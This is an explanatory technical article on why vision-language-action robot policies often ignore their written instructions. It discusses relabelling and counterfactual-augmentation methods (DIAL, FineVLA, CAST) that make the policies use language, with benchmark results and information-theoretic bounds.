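# Training methods that make robot manipulation policies use their language instructions

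## How a robot policy can succeed without using its instruction

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers start from a vision-language model, a neural network pretrained on large collections of images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. They hope the pretrained model's knowledge of words and objects will carry over, so that one policy can do many tasks in the same room and a user can choose one by describing it in ordinary language.

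Several widely used policies complete many of their benchmark tasks without an instruction, and carry out a scene's usual task even when the instruction asks for something else. Much of the evidence concerns three of them: OpenVLA-OFT, with about seven billion parameters, and π0 and its successor π0.5, with about three billion each. All three predict an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions, execute some or all of it, and then predict the next chunk from a new image.

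### What the training loss measures

These policies learn by imitation learning, which means training a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. A person steers the arm through a task. The recording stores the camera images v and the actions a, together with an instruction l that describes the task. Training then adjusts the policy π(a | v, l) to make the recorded actions probable, by minimising the loss

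L = −E[log π(a | v, l)],

where E is the average over the dataset. (π0 and π0.5 use flow matching, a technique that turns random noise into an action chunk, and minimise a squared error instead. Their target is still the recorded action for the recorded image and instruction.)

This loss depends on what the policy would do in a scene under a different instruction only if the dataset also contains a recording of another task in that scene. Such recordings are scarce. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that a recording of T frames contains T images and T actions but only one instruction, and that recordings with different instructions rarely contain similar frames. In their example, a drawer in view usually means that the instruction is about opening or closing it.

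Information theory puts a ceiling on how much the instruction can then contribute. Write H(l | v) for the uncertainty about the instruction, in bits, that remains once the image is known. The conditional mutual information I(a; l | v) is the amount by which the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action when the image is already known. It has two equivalent forms:

I(a; l | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, l)

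I(a; l | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | v, a) ≤ H(l | v)

The inequality holds because H(l | v, a), the uncertainty about the instruction once the image and action are known, cannot be negative.

The consequence for training follows from the form with action entropies. A policy with both inputs can at best reach a loss of H(a | v, l). A vision-only policy, which never receives the instruction, can at best reach H(a | v). The gap between them is exactly I(a; l | v), so

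best loss with instruction ≤ best vision-only loss ≤ best loss with instruction + H(l | v).

Xu and colleagues derive this result, and Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, build on the same bound.

Suppose that a dataset holds 100 demonstrations that begin from the same image. If all 100 show the bowl going onto the stove, the image settles the instruction, H(l | v) is 0 bits, and a vision-only policy loses nothing. If 95 show that task and 5 show the bowl going into a drawer,

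H(l | v) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

When demonstrations are split evenly between two tasks, the instruction provides 1 bit of information about which task to perform. A vision-only policy's loss increases by the full amount if the two tasks call for wholly different actions, and by less if the actions overlap. In the 95-to-5 case, the increase is about 4.3 bits on each drawer demonstration and 0.07 bits on each of the others, so the five drawer demonstrations account for roughly three quarters of the total.

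These figures apply to the opening image. Once the arm has moved towards the drawer, the image shows which task is under way, and almost no uncertainty remains. If that happens a fifth of the way through each recording, ignoring the instruction adds at most 0.2 bits per frame on average to a vision-only policy's loss, even in the evenly split scene. At run time, though, the opening moves decide which task the robot performs, so a small part of the loss covers the moves that matter most to the user.

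Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, call the resulting failure a vision shortcut, in which the policy infers the task from the scene and acts on it regardless of the instruction. The bound implies that when H(l | v) is small, a policy with the shortcut and a policy that uses its instruction properly have nearly equal losses. Xu and colleagues conclude from the bound that training ends in a policy with the shortcut, but that doesn't follow, because which policy training finds also depends on the model. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several policies on the same two simulated tasks, with a different camera viewpoint for each task, and then paired the instruction for one task with the viewpoint of the other. A small policy called SmolVLA never followed the viewpoint. When they rebuilt it on PaliGemma,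 the vision-language model behind π0, it became the most shortcut-prone of the SmolVLA variants.

### Deleting the instruction on LIBERO

Fang and colleagues tested how well three robot policies perform without their instructions. They ran the officially released versions on LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark with four suites of ten tasks, and removed the instruction at run time.

| Policy | Input | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
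|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | image and instruction | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | image only | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% |
| π0.5 | image and instruction | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| π0.5 | image only | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% |
| π0 | image and instruction | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% | 94.2% |
| π0 | image only | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% |

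OpenVLA-OFT keeps more than two thirds of its average success and loses almost nothing on the Object suite, but all three policies fall to about 10% or less on the Goal suite. This is because all ten Goal tasks share one scene, so at the start of an episode only the instruction identifies the task, and H(l | v) is log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. A policy that always performed the same Goal task would score 10%, about what OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 score. In the other suites, the scene largely reveals the task. The ten Spatial tasks share one goal and differ only in where the objects start, which makes the instruction redundant by construction, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes.

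There is some disagreement about which suites show a large drop in performance when the instruction is removed or changed. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) also gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions and also found it almost unaffected on Object, but they report a large drop only on the Long suite. Other evidence points to Goal. In *When Does Language Matter?* (2026), a policy that scored 97.9% on Goal in English fell to between 6% and 15% with translated instructions, while on Object it stayed near 98% in French and Spanish.

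The low scores of π0 are harder to interpret. The policy did not see empty instructions in training, and the arm may fail for that reason alone. Using a generic command instead helps little. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced every instruction with a command such as "do something", and π0 reached 29.2% on Spatial, 43.4% on Object, 30.2% on Long and 2.2% on Goal. So π0 depends on a familiar instruction even in scenes that already reveal the task, but this is poor evidence that it understands the instruction.

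Training a policy without instructions from the start shows more clearly how well it can do from the image alone. Lian and colleagues trained a policy this way, and its success rates were close to those of the same model trained with instructions on Spatial (90.2% vs. 97.8%), Object (99.6% vs. 98.8%) and Long (86.0% vs. 92.0%). On Goal, the vision-only policy reached 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for the model trained with instructions. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, the rates were 44.6% without instructions and 47.8% with them.

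Lian and colleagues also trained on two sets of real-robot recordings, BridgeData V2 (about 60,000 trajectories) and Fractal. The vision-only policy reached an action loss of 0.13 and the full policy 0.08. They describe these losses as comparable, but the vision-only loss is more than 50% higher, so the instruction carried information in this more varied data. The vision-only policy also completed almost no tasks on SimplerEnv, a simulation benchmark for policies trained on real-robot data. The evidence that training data encourages policies to ignore the instruction is therefore weaker for real, varied recordings than for LIBERO.

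### Instruction sensitivity and goal binding

Success on the Goal suite collapses without the instruction, so the policies must use it there. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a policy of about 90 million parameters with no language encoder. Instead of text, the policy received a task number and used it to look up a learned vector. It scored 98.8% on Goal, 99.0% on Spatial, 100% on Object and 92.4% on Long. The number identifies which of the ten tasks to perform, so the policy does not rely on vision alone, but it nearly matches the best published scores on three suites without reading any text. A ten-way lookup supplies all 3.3 bits that a Goal instruction can contribute to the training loss.

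Instruction sensitivity is the degree to which a policy's actions change when only the instruction changes. Goal binding is stricter, because it requires the policy to choose the object, place and action that the instruction names in the current scene, even when no demonstration contained that combination. Jiang and colleagues' small policy is sensitive to its task number, but it cannot act on a request outside its task list.

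Three tests help distinguish these properties with any training method: removing the instruction, changing the instruction while the scene stays fixed, and changing the scene while the instruction stays fixed. The table shows the expected outcome of each test for a policy that acts on the scene alone, one that matches the instruction to a memorized motion, and one with goal binding.

| What selects the action | No instruction | New instruction, same scene | Same instruction, named object elsewhere |
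|---|---|---|---|
| The scene (vision shortcut) | Performs the scene's usual task | Performs the scene's usual task | Goes to the usual place |
| A remembered motion for the instruction | Cannot identify the task | Goes where the named object stood in training | Goes to the usual place |
| The named object in the present scene (goal binding) | Cannot identify the task unless the scene reveals it | Goes to the named object | Goes to the named object |

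Removing the instruction tests only whether a policy's success depends on it; it does not test goal binding. If the policy still succeeds, it did not need the instruction for those tasks, though it might respond to one that contradicted the scene. If it fails, it may need only a familiar string of words, as π0 seems to.

Changing the instruction while keeping the scene fixed directly measures a policy's sensitivity to the instruction. Fei and colleagues replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in a scene containing both objects, and made similar substitutions in other scenes. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arm still tended to carry out the original task. A success rate alone would not reveal this tendency, so Fang and colleagues, whose benchmark LIBERO-CF consists of such substitutions, report a grounding rate, the share of trials in which the gripper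 touches the object named in the instruction. They also separate faithful success (completing the instructed task) from biased success (completing the scene's usual training task).

Instructions can also differ in more than the object they name. In *RoboInF*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) use six to twelve versions of each of eight tasks. They keep the scene and the robot's starting state the same across versions of a task and vary details such as the order of switches, the route or the opening angle. They tested two manipulation policies and two general-purpose models acting as robot agents, and all four completed tasks more often than they met every condition in the instruction.

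A policy that changes its action when the instruction changes may still not do what was asked. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six policies for a different object in an unchanged scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT and two others went to the location of the scene's original task. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 responded to the new instruction but went to where the newly named object had stood in training. These last three policies show instruction sensitivity without goal binding, a pattern known as trajectory retrieval, in which the instruction triggers a behaviour demonstrated in training instead of the one requested.

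When Zhang and colleagues kept the instruction fixed but swapped the named object with another, five of the six policies closed the gripper almost exclusively at the old location, on the wrong object. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. That count fell to 29 after they excluded new positions that matched another task's training location, where a remembered motion could have produced the hit. This test alone doesn't show whether a failure came from a vision shortcut or a remembered motion, because both send the gripper to the usual place, but the trials with a new instruction do.

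The change has to alter the action that the task requires. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, distinguish such changes from rewordings and new object colours, under which the old motion may still succeed. The distance a target is moved also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' trials, π0-FAST reached 80% of targets moved by less than 20 cm and 3% of those moved by more than 30 cm. A short displacement can make a policy look better at locating objects than it is, because small visual corrections to a familiar movement may be enough to reach the target.

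An ordinary benchmark score is not evidence of sensitivity or binding, because the benchmark pairs scenes and instructions as the training data did. On the Spatial, Object and Long suites, a policy of any of the three kinds can reach the expected object and earn the same score. On Goal, the vision shortcut doesn't work, but remembered motions are still enough. *InstructMove* (2026) notes that a policy may succeed because the target is visually obvious, or fail because it grasps badly after choosing correctly. The first object the gripper touches is often better evidence of what the policy took from its instruction than whether it completed the task.

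## Relabelling recorded behaviour with new instructions (DIAL)

Hindsight relabelling changes what a policy learns from its instructions by keeping the robot recordings as they are and giving them new instructions that describe what the robot actually did. If an operator with the command "pick up the can" took the can on the left, then "pick up the left can" also accurately describes that recording. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where it turns a failed attempt at one goal into a successful example of another. In imitation learning, it produces more training examples from existing demonstrations without any more robot time.

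### Human labels on play data

An early version of relabelling for robot manipulation used play data, which are recordings of an operator moving objects about without an assigned task. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) cut these recordings into short windows. For some windows, people wrote an instruction that the behaviour would have fulfilled. For the rest, the final image served as the goal, and one policy learned from both kinds of goal. At test time, the policy received its goals only as language. Because the image goals needed no labelling, people had to label less than 1% of the data.

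A policy trained on ordinary demonstrations of predefined tasks succeeded 20.0% of the time. A policy trained on the same amount of play data succeeded 47.1% of the time, and one trained on all the play data succeeded 68.6% of the time. The amount of data therefore can't explain the 27-point difference between the first two policies.

### How DIAL labels a large dataset

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, used a model for most of the labelling in their method, DIAL (data-driven instruction augmentation for language-conditioned control). Their 80,000 demonstrations came from a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen, where operators had followed 551 fixed commands such as "pick water bottle".

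People first labelled a small part of the data, 2,800 recordings. They saw the first and last camera frames of each recording and wrote the instruction they would give a robot to get from the first to the last. Each recording received two instructions, which gave 5,600 recording-instruction pairs.

Xiao and colleagues then used these pairs to fine-tune CLIP, a vision-language model that turns images and sentences into vectors and places matching ones close together. A small added network merged the vectors of the two frames into a single vector u for the recording, and CLIP's text encoder produced a vector w for the description. For a batch of recordings and their descriptions, the loss was

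L = −Σₙ [ log( exp(uₙ·wₙ/α) / Σₖ exp(uₙ·wₖ/α) ) + log( exp(uₙ·wₙ/α) / Σₖ exp(uₖ·wₙ/α) ) ].

The first term is small when the model picks the right description for recording n from all those in the batch, and the second is small when it picks the right recording for description n. The constant α sets how sharply the model separates good matches from poor ones.

Next came the candidate instructions, 18,719 in all, which Xiao and colleagues took from the human descriptions and from suggestions by the language model GPT-3. They prompted GPT-3 to invent details, so that "pick up the orange" might become "retrieve the orange from the sink". Most such details are false for most recordings, and CLIP had to weed them out. For each recording, it gave candidate j the probability

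P(j) = exp(u·wⱼ/α) / Σᵢ exp(u·wᵢ/α).

DIAL selected new instructions for each recording by keeping either the k most probable candidates or every candidate with a probability of at least p. With p = 0.2, a recording could gain between zero and five new instructions, and this setting produced 38,516 new pairs of recording and instruction. DIAL then trained a policy by imitation on the human labels, the original commands and the new pairs.

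Each policy had 80 trials on the real robot, using 60 instructions that were not in the training labels. Training with the new pairs raised the success rate from 42.5% (34 trials) to 60.0% (48 trials). Success rose from 46% to 68% on instructions about spatial relations, such as "raise the left most can", and from 60.0% to 66.7% on rephrased commands. On new kinds of task, such as moving an object away from the others, it rose from 15.4% to 30.8%, which would fit two and four successes in 13 trials.

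Rewording instructions without reference to the recorded images reduced success, to 27.5% when Xiao and colleagues replaced words with synonyms and to 30.0% when GPT-3 rewrote whole instructions. So the benefit came from labels that described something visible in the particular recording. A test with three cans gives direct evidence that DIAL made the policy more sensitive to instructions. The DIAL policy took the left, middle or right can as instructed, while policies trained without DIAL labels repeated one motion or chose a can at random.

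### Wrong labels

Many of the instructions CLIP proposed were wrong. Xiao and colleagues asked people to check its proposals for 50 recordings and compared the estimated accuracy with the success of the policies trained on the relabelled data.

| Selection rule | New pairs | Labels judged true | Success on unseen instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Best 3 | 240,000 | 65.3% | 48.8% |
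| Best 10 | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| Probability at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| Probability at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Probability at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

With 80 trials per policy, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the order of the two strictest settings is unreliable. But the largest set, with ten labels per recording, clearly hurt the policy, which scored below the 42.5% it reached without relabelling. Even for the best policy, nearly a third of the new training labels were false.

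The kind of labelling error matters as well as the number of errors. In *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) used Flamingo, a model that generates its own text and so needs no list of candidate labels. They trained an agent in a simulated house, leaving out every recording that mentioned any of ten target objects. They then put the agent in a room with all ten and had it lift something about 10,000 times under the instruction "Lift an object". Flamingo named the object in each final image, and the agent trained again with these names in its instructions. Its success at lifting a requested object rose from 7.1%, roughly chance, to 64.4%. Training with perfect labels gave 97.9%.

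Only 54.7% of Flamingo's labels contained the object's usual name. When Sumers and colleagues added example images and answers to the prompt, the share rose to 77.2%, but the agent's success fell to 52.9%. Without examples, Flamingo's wrong labels mostly mentioned none of the ten objects. These labels did little harm because no test instruction used those words. With examples, a wrong label usually named another object in the room, which taught the agent a false meaning for a word it would need in testing. However, the examples made Flamingo's confidence more useful for filtering labels. Discarding the least confident half of the labels written with examples raised success to 78.6%, compared with 66.1% when the same filter was applied to labels written without them.

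### What a new label cannot add

The actions already in the dataset limit what relabelling can achieve. The earlier identity for the information that the instruction provides about the action gives a second ceiling (for discrete actions, which DIAL's policy predicts):

I(a; l | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, l) ≤ H(a | v).

Relabelling does not change the images or actions, so H(a | v), the variety of actions recorded for an image, stays the same as long as each recording keeps its weight in training. Better labels can lower H(a | v, l), the uncertainty about the action that remains once the instruction is known, but the information the instruction gives about the action cannot exceed H(a | v).

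Suppose 100 demonstrations, all labelled "pick up the can", start from the same image of two cans. If 50 take the left can and 50 the right, the label provides no information about which can to take. If they are relabelled "pick up the left can" and "pick up the right can", the instruction provides one bit of information about that choice, with no new robot data. This is probably how DIAL taught its policy to choose among three cans, since the 551 original commands did not distinguish them by position.

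If all 100 demonstrations take the left can, "pick up the left can" is just as true and detailed, but the policy still has only one action to learn for that image and can ignore the new label without performing worse. Ten different wordings would raise H(l | v) to as much as 3.3 bits, but I(a; l | v) would stay at zero. A dataset can therefore have very varied language and still allow the vision shortcut. Most LIBERO scenes are like this.

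Play data differ because the robot may open a drawer, push a block or press a button from nearly the same starting image, so H(a | v) is high before anyone writes a label. An instruction for each window then distinguishes these behaviours, and a policy that ignored it would often predict the wrong one. Sumers and colleagues created similar variety by letting their agent lift whichever object it chose.

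High success in a single playroom doesn't establish goal binding, however, because a remembered motion for each instruction may be enough when the same objects stay in familiar places. Sumers and colleagues ran a harder test by giving five objects random colours in every episode and having Flamingo label each recording by colour. The agent then lifted an object of the requested colour in 80.6% of trials, up from 18.4%. A motion tied to the word "red" could not achieve that, because the red object kept changing. Every pairing of colour and object could occur in training, though, so the result does not cover new combinations.

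When a dataset shows only one behaviour per scene, actions for other behaviours have to be added. CAST, a later method, adds them and compares the resulting policy with one trained on hindsight labels alone.

### Labels that describe how to act

DIAL's labels came from the first and last frames, so they could not describe how the robot had performed the task. *FineVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used labels that did. It gathered 972,247 trajectories from ten open datasets and selected 47,159 that represented different ways of doing each task. A vision-language model described each trajectory step by step, including the arm used, the point of contact, the approach and the path. People then corrected the descriptions against the video. The average label grew from 9.3 words to 96.8.

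Hu and colleagues then trained policies on mixtures of the detailed and original labels. In all three combinations of dataset and model, policies succeeded most often on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, when a third to a half of the training examples had detailed labels. In the strongest combination, the success rate on the easier tasks was 71.8% with original labels only, 78.3% with detailed labels only and 86.8% with equal shares of each. They suggest that the short original labels preserve the wording people use for a task, which is rare in the detailed labels.

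The improvement may not come from wording alone. In the larger data mixture, the detailed labels covered 5,872 selected trajectories, while the original labels covered all 86,662, so adjusting the ratio also changed how often each recording appeared in training.

Hu and colleagues used a real two-armed robot to test pairs of instructions in nearly identical scenes, with ten trials per instruction. They gave partial credit for completed steps and scaled the scores to 100.

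| What the instruction specified | Original labels only | Equal shares | Detailed labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object colour | 22 | 40 | 25 |
| Object pose (standing or lying) | 24 | 47 | 41 |
| Approach direction | 60 | 78 | 70 |
| Rotation direction | 76 | 86 | 80 |
| Which arm to use | 60 | 64 | 60 |
| An unseen combination of arm and target | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The gains of 23 points for pose and 18 for approach direction are in partial credit, not in the percentage of trials where the robot complied. The original labels generally left both details out. Before the test, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned each policy on 50 demonstrations of each of 12 tasks. That number matches their two general tasks plus both versions of the five paired ones. If those were the tasks, each policy had seen both actions in almost the same scene, where better labels can help. On the unseen combination, which asked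 for the left arm to place an object in the right bowl, the best policy scored only 10. Learning to respond to each detail did not let it combine them in a new way, which goal binding requires.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, got a less favourable result with instructions about how to act. They tested five policies on SimplerEnv and collected the failed episodes. A vision-language model analysed each failure and wrote a correction, such as a different height or direction for the gripper. They then reran the episode with the correction added to the instruction, with the opposite correction added, and with no correction but a new random seed.

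For the three general-purpose policies, the plain retry turned 28.2% of failures into successes, the correction 12.8% and the reversed correction 11.8%. For two policies built to follow instructions better, the rates were 11.2%, 6.8% and 3.4%. The retry had an advantage because the corrected episodes kept the random seed with which the policy had just failed, so the reversed correction is the fairer comparison. None of the five policies did significantly better with the correction than with the reversed correction.

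Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was having only one instruction per recording. They divided 43,771 BridgeData V2 recordings into segments and added a sentence describing the robot's movement in each segment, leaving the images and actions unchanged. To measure the effect, they gave each policy a correction and its reverse, then counted how often the arm's two paths differed in the requested direction. Policies trained without the new sentences scored about 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and policies trained with them scored about 84%.

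So relabelling old actions increased instruction sensitivity. This fits the ceiling, because an arm mid-recording may move in several directions from similar images. But task success did not improve consistently, and the new sensitivity was narrow. Park and colleagues built three tests in which only the instruction specified how to succeed. Among successful episodes, the retrained policies grasped the named end of a carrot 35.3% of the time and put a spoon on the named half of a towel 44.4% of the time, where chance was 50%. In the third test, a transparent barrier blocked one side of the carrot and the instruction named the open side, but the arm passed over the barrier in every successful episode.

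Most of the added sentences described directions of motion, and few mentioned parts of objects or which side to approach from. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, tested details that their labels and demonstrations had covered. The two studies suggest that a policy learns to respond to the kinds of detail in its training labels and generalises little beyond them.

### Finding labels that are wrong

Relabelling can also repair instructions that describe the wrong task. *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding them. It compares each recording with the 30 most similar ones and with the average recording of every task. It does this separately for each camera and for the robot's movements, and estimates the probability of every task from each of these sources. It then combines the estimates,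 giving more weight to the more certain ones, and flags a recording when the most probable task differs from the label. The method works only with a fixed list of tasks.

To test it, Holk and colleagues gave 30% of LIBERO demonstrations a wrong label and trained SmolVLA with and without the flagged recordings.

| LIBERO suite | All recordings | Flagged recordings removed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 58.7% | 77.5% |
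| Spatial | 70.3% | 76.7% |
| Long | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Object | 86.2% | 83.2% |

Only the Goal result is clearly larger than the variation between training runs. Wrong labels do more harm in Goal than in suites where the policy can also identify the task from the scene. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine Goal tasks, the instruction would provide about 1.5 bits of information about the task at the start of an episode, instead of 3.3 with correct labels.

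Removing the flagged recordings led to an improvement that the Object suite's own scores don't show. When Holk and colleagues asked for a different object from the one in the scene's training task, success rose from 15.0% to 30.9%. The robot grasped the requested object in 41.4% of trials, up from 28.3%, and the scene's usual object in 14.3%, down from 40.3%. A likely reason is that a wrongly labelled Object demonstration shows the robot performing the scene's usual task under an instruction for something else, which directly teaches the vision shortcut. Two other filters, one based on DIAL's scoring, also raised success to about 30%, so the benefit doesn't depend on this particular method. Even with the cleaner data, the policy failed to grasp the requested object in more than half the trials.

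Removing a mislabelled recording also removes a valid example of how to move. Holk and colleagues again corrupted 30% of the labels, this time in a set of 1,260 demonstrations for a real robot, and trained π0.5 on the set. The policy succeeded in 73.8% of trials with the wrong labels left in, 78.8% after they removed the flagged recordings and 90.0% after they relabelled those recordings instead. On placing objects, which requires the most precise control, removal lowered success from 50% to 40%, while relabelling raised it to 65%.

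## Several instructions and actions for the same scene (CAST)

When every recording of a scene shows the same behaviour, relabelling cannot supply different actions, so *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates them. The method, counterfactual augmentation with synthetic trajectories, adds instructions that the robot could have carried out in a recorded scene but that differ from the task it performed. It pairs each of these counterfactual instructions with a short synthetic movement. Glossop and colleagues developed CAST for mobile robots that drive through buildings and parks, and also applied it to a robot arm.

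### From one recording to several branches

In the navigation version, rules divide each recording into short segments and label each with one of six atomic commands: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop. The boundaries between segments are decision points, where the robot could have done something else.

The navigation recordings had no instructions, so a vision-language model wrote hindsight labels for them from the camera images. In a second pass, it compared these labels with the atomic commands and discarded labels that contradicted the robot's movement, such as an instruction to move down the right side of a hallway when the robot had turned left.

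The model then proposed alternatives based on the images from the decision points, the atomic commands and the hindsight labels. For each alternative, it chose a decision point and wrote a new instruction and the atomic command that would begin to carry it out. In an example from the prompt, a robot goes forward twice and then turns left, under the instruction "Move towards the door on the left". The alternative is to turn right before that turn, under the instruction "Move away from the door on the left".

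A separate network, the atomic policy, takes an image and one of the six commands and predicts an action chunk. CAST attaches this chunk to the original recording at the decision point and labels the whole branch, from the start of the recording to the end of the chunk, with the new instruction. A VLA then trains on the branches and on the original recordings with their hindsight labels. Its training data therefore pairs the same image at a decision point with several instructions that call for different actions.

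CAST works only if the atomic policy follows its commands, but that policy is trained on the same recordings that lead a VLA to ignore instructions. The atomic policy is less prone to this failure because the rules compute each command from the robot's recorded movement. A policy can often infer an ordinary instruction from the image, but if robots in similar corridors sometimes turned left and sometimes right, the atomic policy needs the command to predict the movement. The commands are also few and short, and a left turn is much the same movement in any corridor, so examples from one place can help in another.

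This advantage is weaker for a robot arm. Glossop and colleagues acknowledge that their navigation commands depend only on the robot's motion, and that other domains would need more careful segmentation. If the command is to reach for a pot, the atomic policy has to find the pot, and it could make the usual movement for that scene instead, as a VLA does.

### How much information the branches add

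Unlike relabelling, CAST raises H(a | v), the variety of actions recorded for an image. Glossop and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much information the instruction then provides about the action. Write o for the robot's observation and c for the atomic command. The instruction determines the action, and the rules determine the command from the action. The command therefore cannot contain more information about the instruction than the action does, which gives

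I(a; l | o) ≥ I(c; l | o) = H(c | o) − H(c | l, o).

The first term on the right, H(c | o), is high when the dataset contains many different commands for the same observation. The second term, H(c | l, o), is low when the instruction makes clear which command to carry out. If every instruction fully determines its command, the second term is zero, and the bound depends only on the number of equally likely commands.

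| Equally likely commands from one observation | Lower bound on I(a; l \| o) |
|---|---|
| 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
| 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |

With six commands, the bound cannot exceed log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Ten new instructions that all begin with "go forward" leave the bound at zero, so the method needs alternatives that start with different movements.

Wrong labels reduce the bound quickly. If two commands are equally likely but the instruction matches the movement only 70% of the time, the second term is 0.88 bits and the bound falls from 1 bit to 0.12. With four equally likely commands and the errors spread evenly over the three wrong commands, the bound falls from 2 bits to 0.64.

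Glossop and colleagues assume that a policy follows instructions better when the instructions provide more information about the action. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for this in *ReSteer*. They estimated how much information instructions provide about the action from the outputs of trained policies. This estimate correlated strongly with how often a policy completed a new task after the instruction changed partway through another one.

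### Results on a robot arm

For the manipulation experiment, Glossop and colleagues used about 60,000 trajectories from BridgeData V2, which already had task instructions, so the hindsight stage was unnecessary. The vision-language model proposed about 500,000 counterfactual labels, roughly eight per trajectory. The researchers trained one policy, CounterfactualVLA, with the resulting branches and a standard VLA without them. Both policies attempted six tasks on a real robot, ten times each per condition. In one condition, the table also held distractors (objects not involved in the task).

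| Instruction | CounterfactualVLA, no distractors | Standard VLA, no distractors | CounterfactualVLA, distractors | Standard VLA, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mushroom | 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Reach for the carrot | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Pick up the frog | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Put the mushroom in the pot | 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Put the mushroom on the cloth | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Put the mushroom on the plate | 5 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
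| Sum of the six tasks | 35 of 60 | 32 of 60 | 32 of 60 | 19 of 60 |

The paper gives a total of 35 for CounterfactualVLA with distractors, but its six individual results add up to 32. The project page, *Counterfactual Labels Improve Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025), describes a gain similar to the one in navigation, where success doubled. But by the individual results, success rose by about two thirds, from 32% to 53%.

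The two policies performed almost equally without distractors, when there were few objects to choose between. This suggests that the branches improved the choice of target more than the arm's general skill. With distractors, the standard VLA put the mushroom on the plate in eight of ten trials but never in the pot or on the cloth. This pattern would occur if the policy usually took the mushroom to the plate whatever the instruction, which would also explain why it did better than CounterfactualVLA on the plate task.

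With 60 trials per policy, the difference of 22 percentage points is about two and a half times its standard error. The results for individual tasks are much less reliable. CounterfactualVLA put the mushroom in the pot three times without distractors and eight times with them, and there is no obvious reason why distractors would help. Glossop and colleagues also report only success, not which object the arm reached for.

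### Results in navigation

The navigation experiment isolates the effect of the branches more clearly, because the standard VLA trained on the same recordings and hindsight labels with the same fine-tuning procedure. Both policies attempted 27 instructions, five times each, across an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park. Glossop and colleagues report 53% success for CounterfactualVLA, 27 percentage points more than the standard VLA. The difference is even larger in their trial-by-trial results, where CounterfactualVLA succeeded in 68 of 135 trials (50%) and the standard VLA in 23 (17%).

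The standard VLA drove competently but largely ignored its instructions. On instructions to keep to a structure, such as "move along the white wall", it succeeded in 2 of 45 trials, compared with 27 of 45 for CounterfactualVLA. The exception was a pillar in the kitchen area, which the standard VLA passed on the requested side in all ten trials and CounterfactualVLA in only two. Hindsight labels can therefore teach a policy to respond to some directions, and adding branches can make a particular behaviour worse.

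On these tasks, a much smaller network trained on the CAST data, which includes counterfactual branches, succeeded in 44 of 135 trials. That was nearly twice as many as the standard three-billion-parameter VLA, which was trained without those branches.

Glossop and colleagues also tried having the vision-language model choose atomic commands from the current image while the robot was driving, with the atomic policy carrying them out. This succeeded in only 26 of 135 trials, partly because the model misjudged the geometry of the scene. At run time the model has to choose a command at every step, whereas when it labels recordings afterwards it can select the moments for which it has a sensible alternative.

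### Label errors and missing images

Many of the hindsight and counterfactual labels were wrong. Glossop and colleagues asked 11 people to judge 20 of each. A label counted as correct only if it passed every check, including whether it named the right objects and motion. About 60% of the hindsight labels and 70% of the counterfactual ones passed, but samples of 20 are too small to establish that the counterfactual labels were more accurate. Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) object in *CounterAlign* that this kind of labelling is expensive and inherits the weak spatial and physical reasoning of vision-language models. The navigation results show that a policy can improve despite the errors, but a wrong counterfactual label still teaches it to make a movement that the instruction does not describe.

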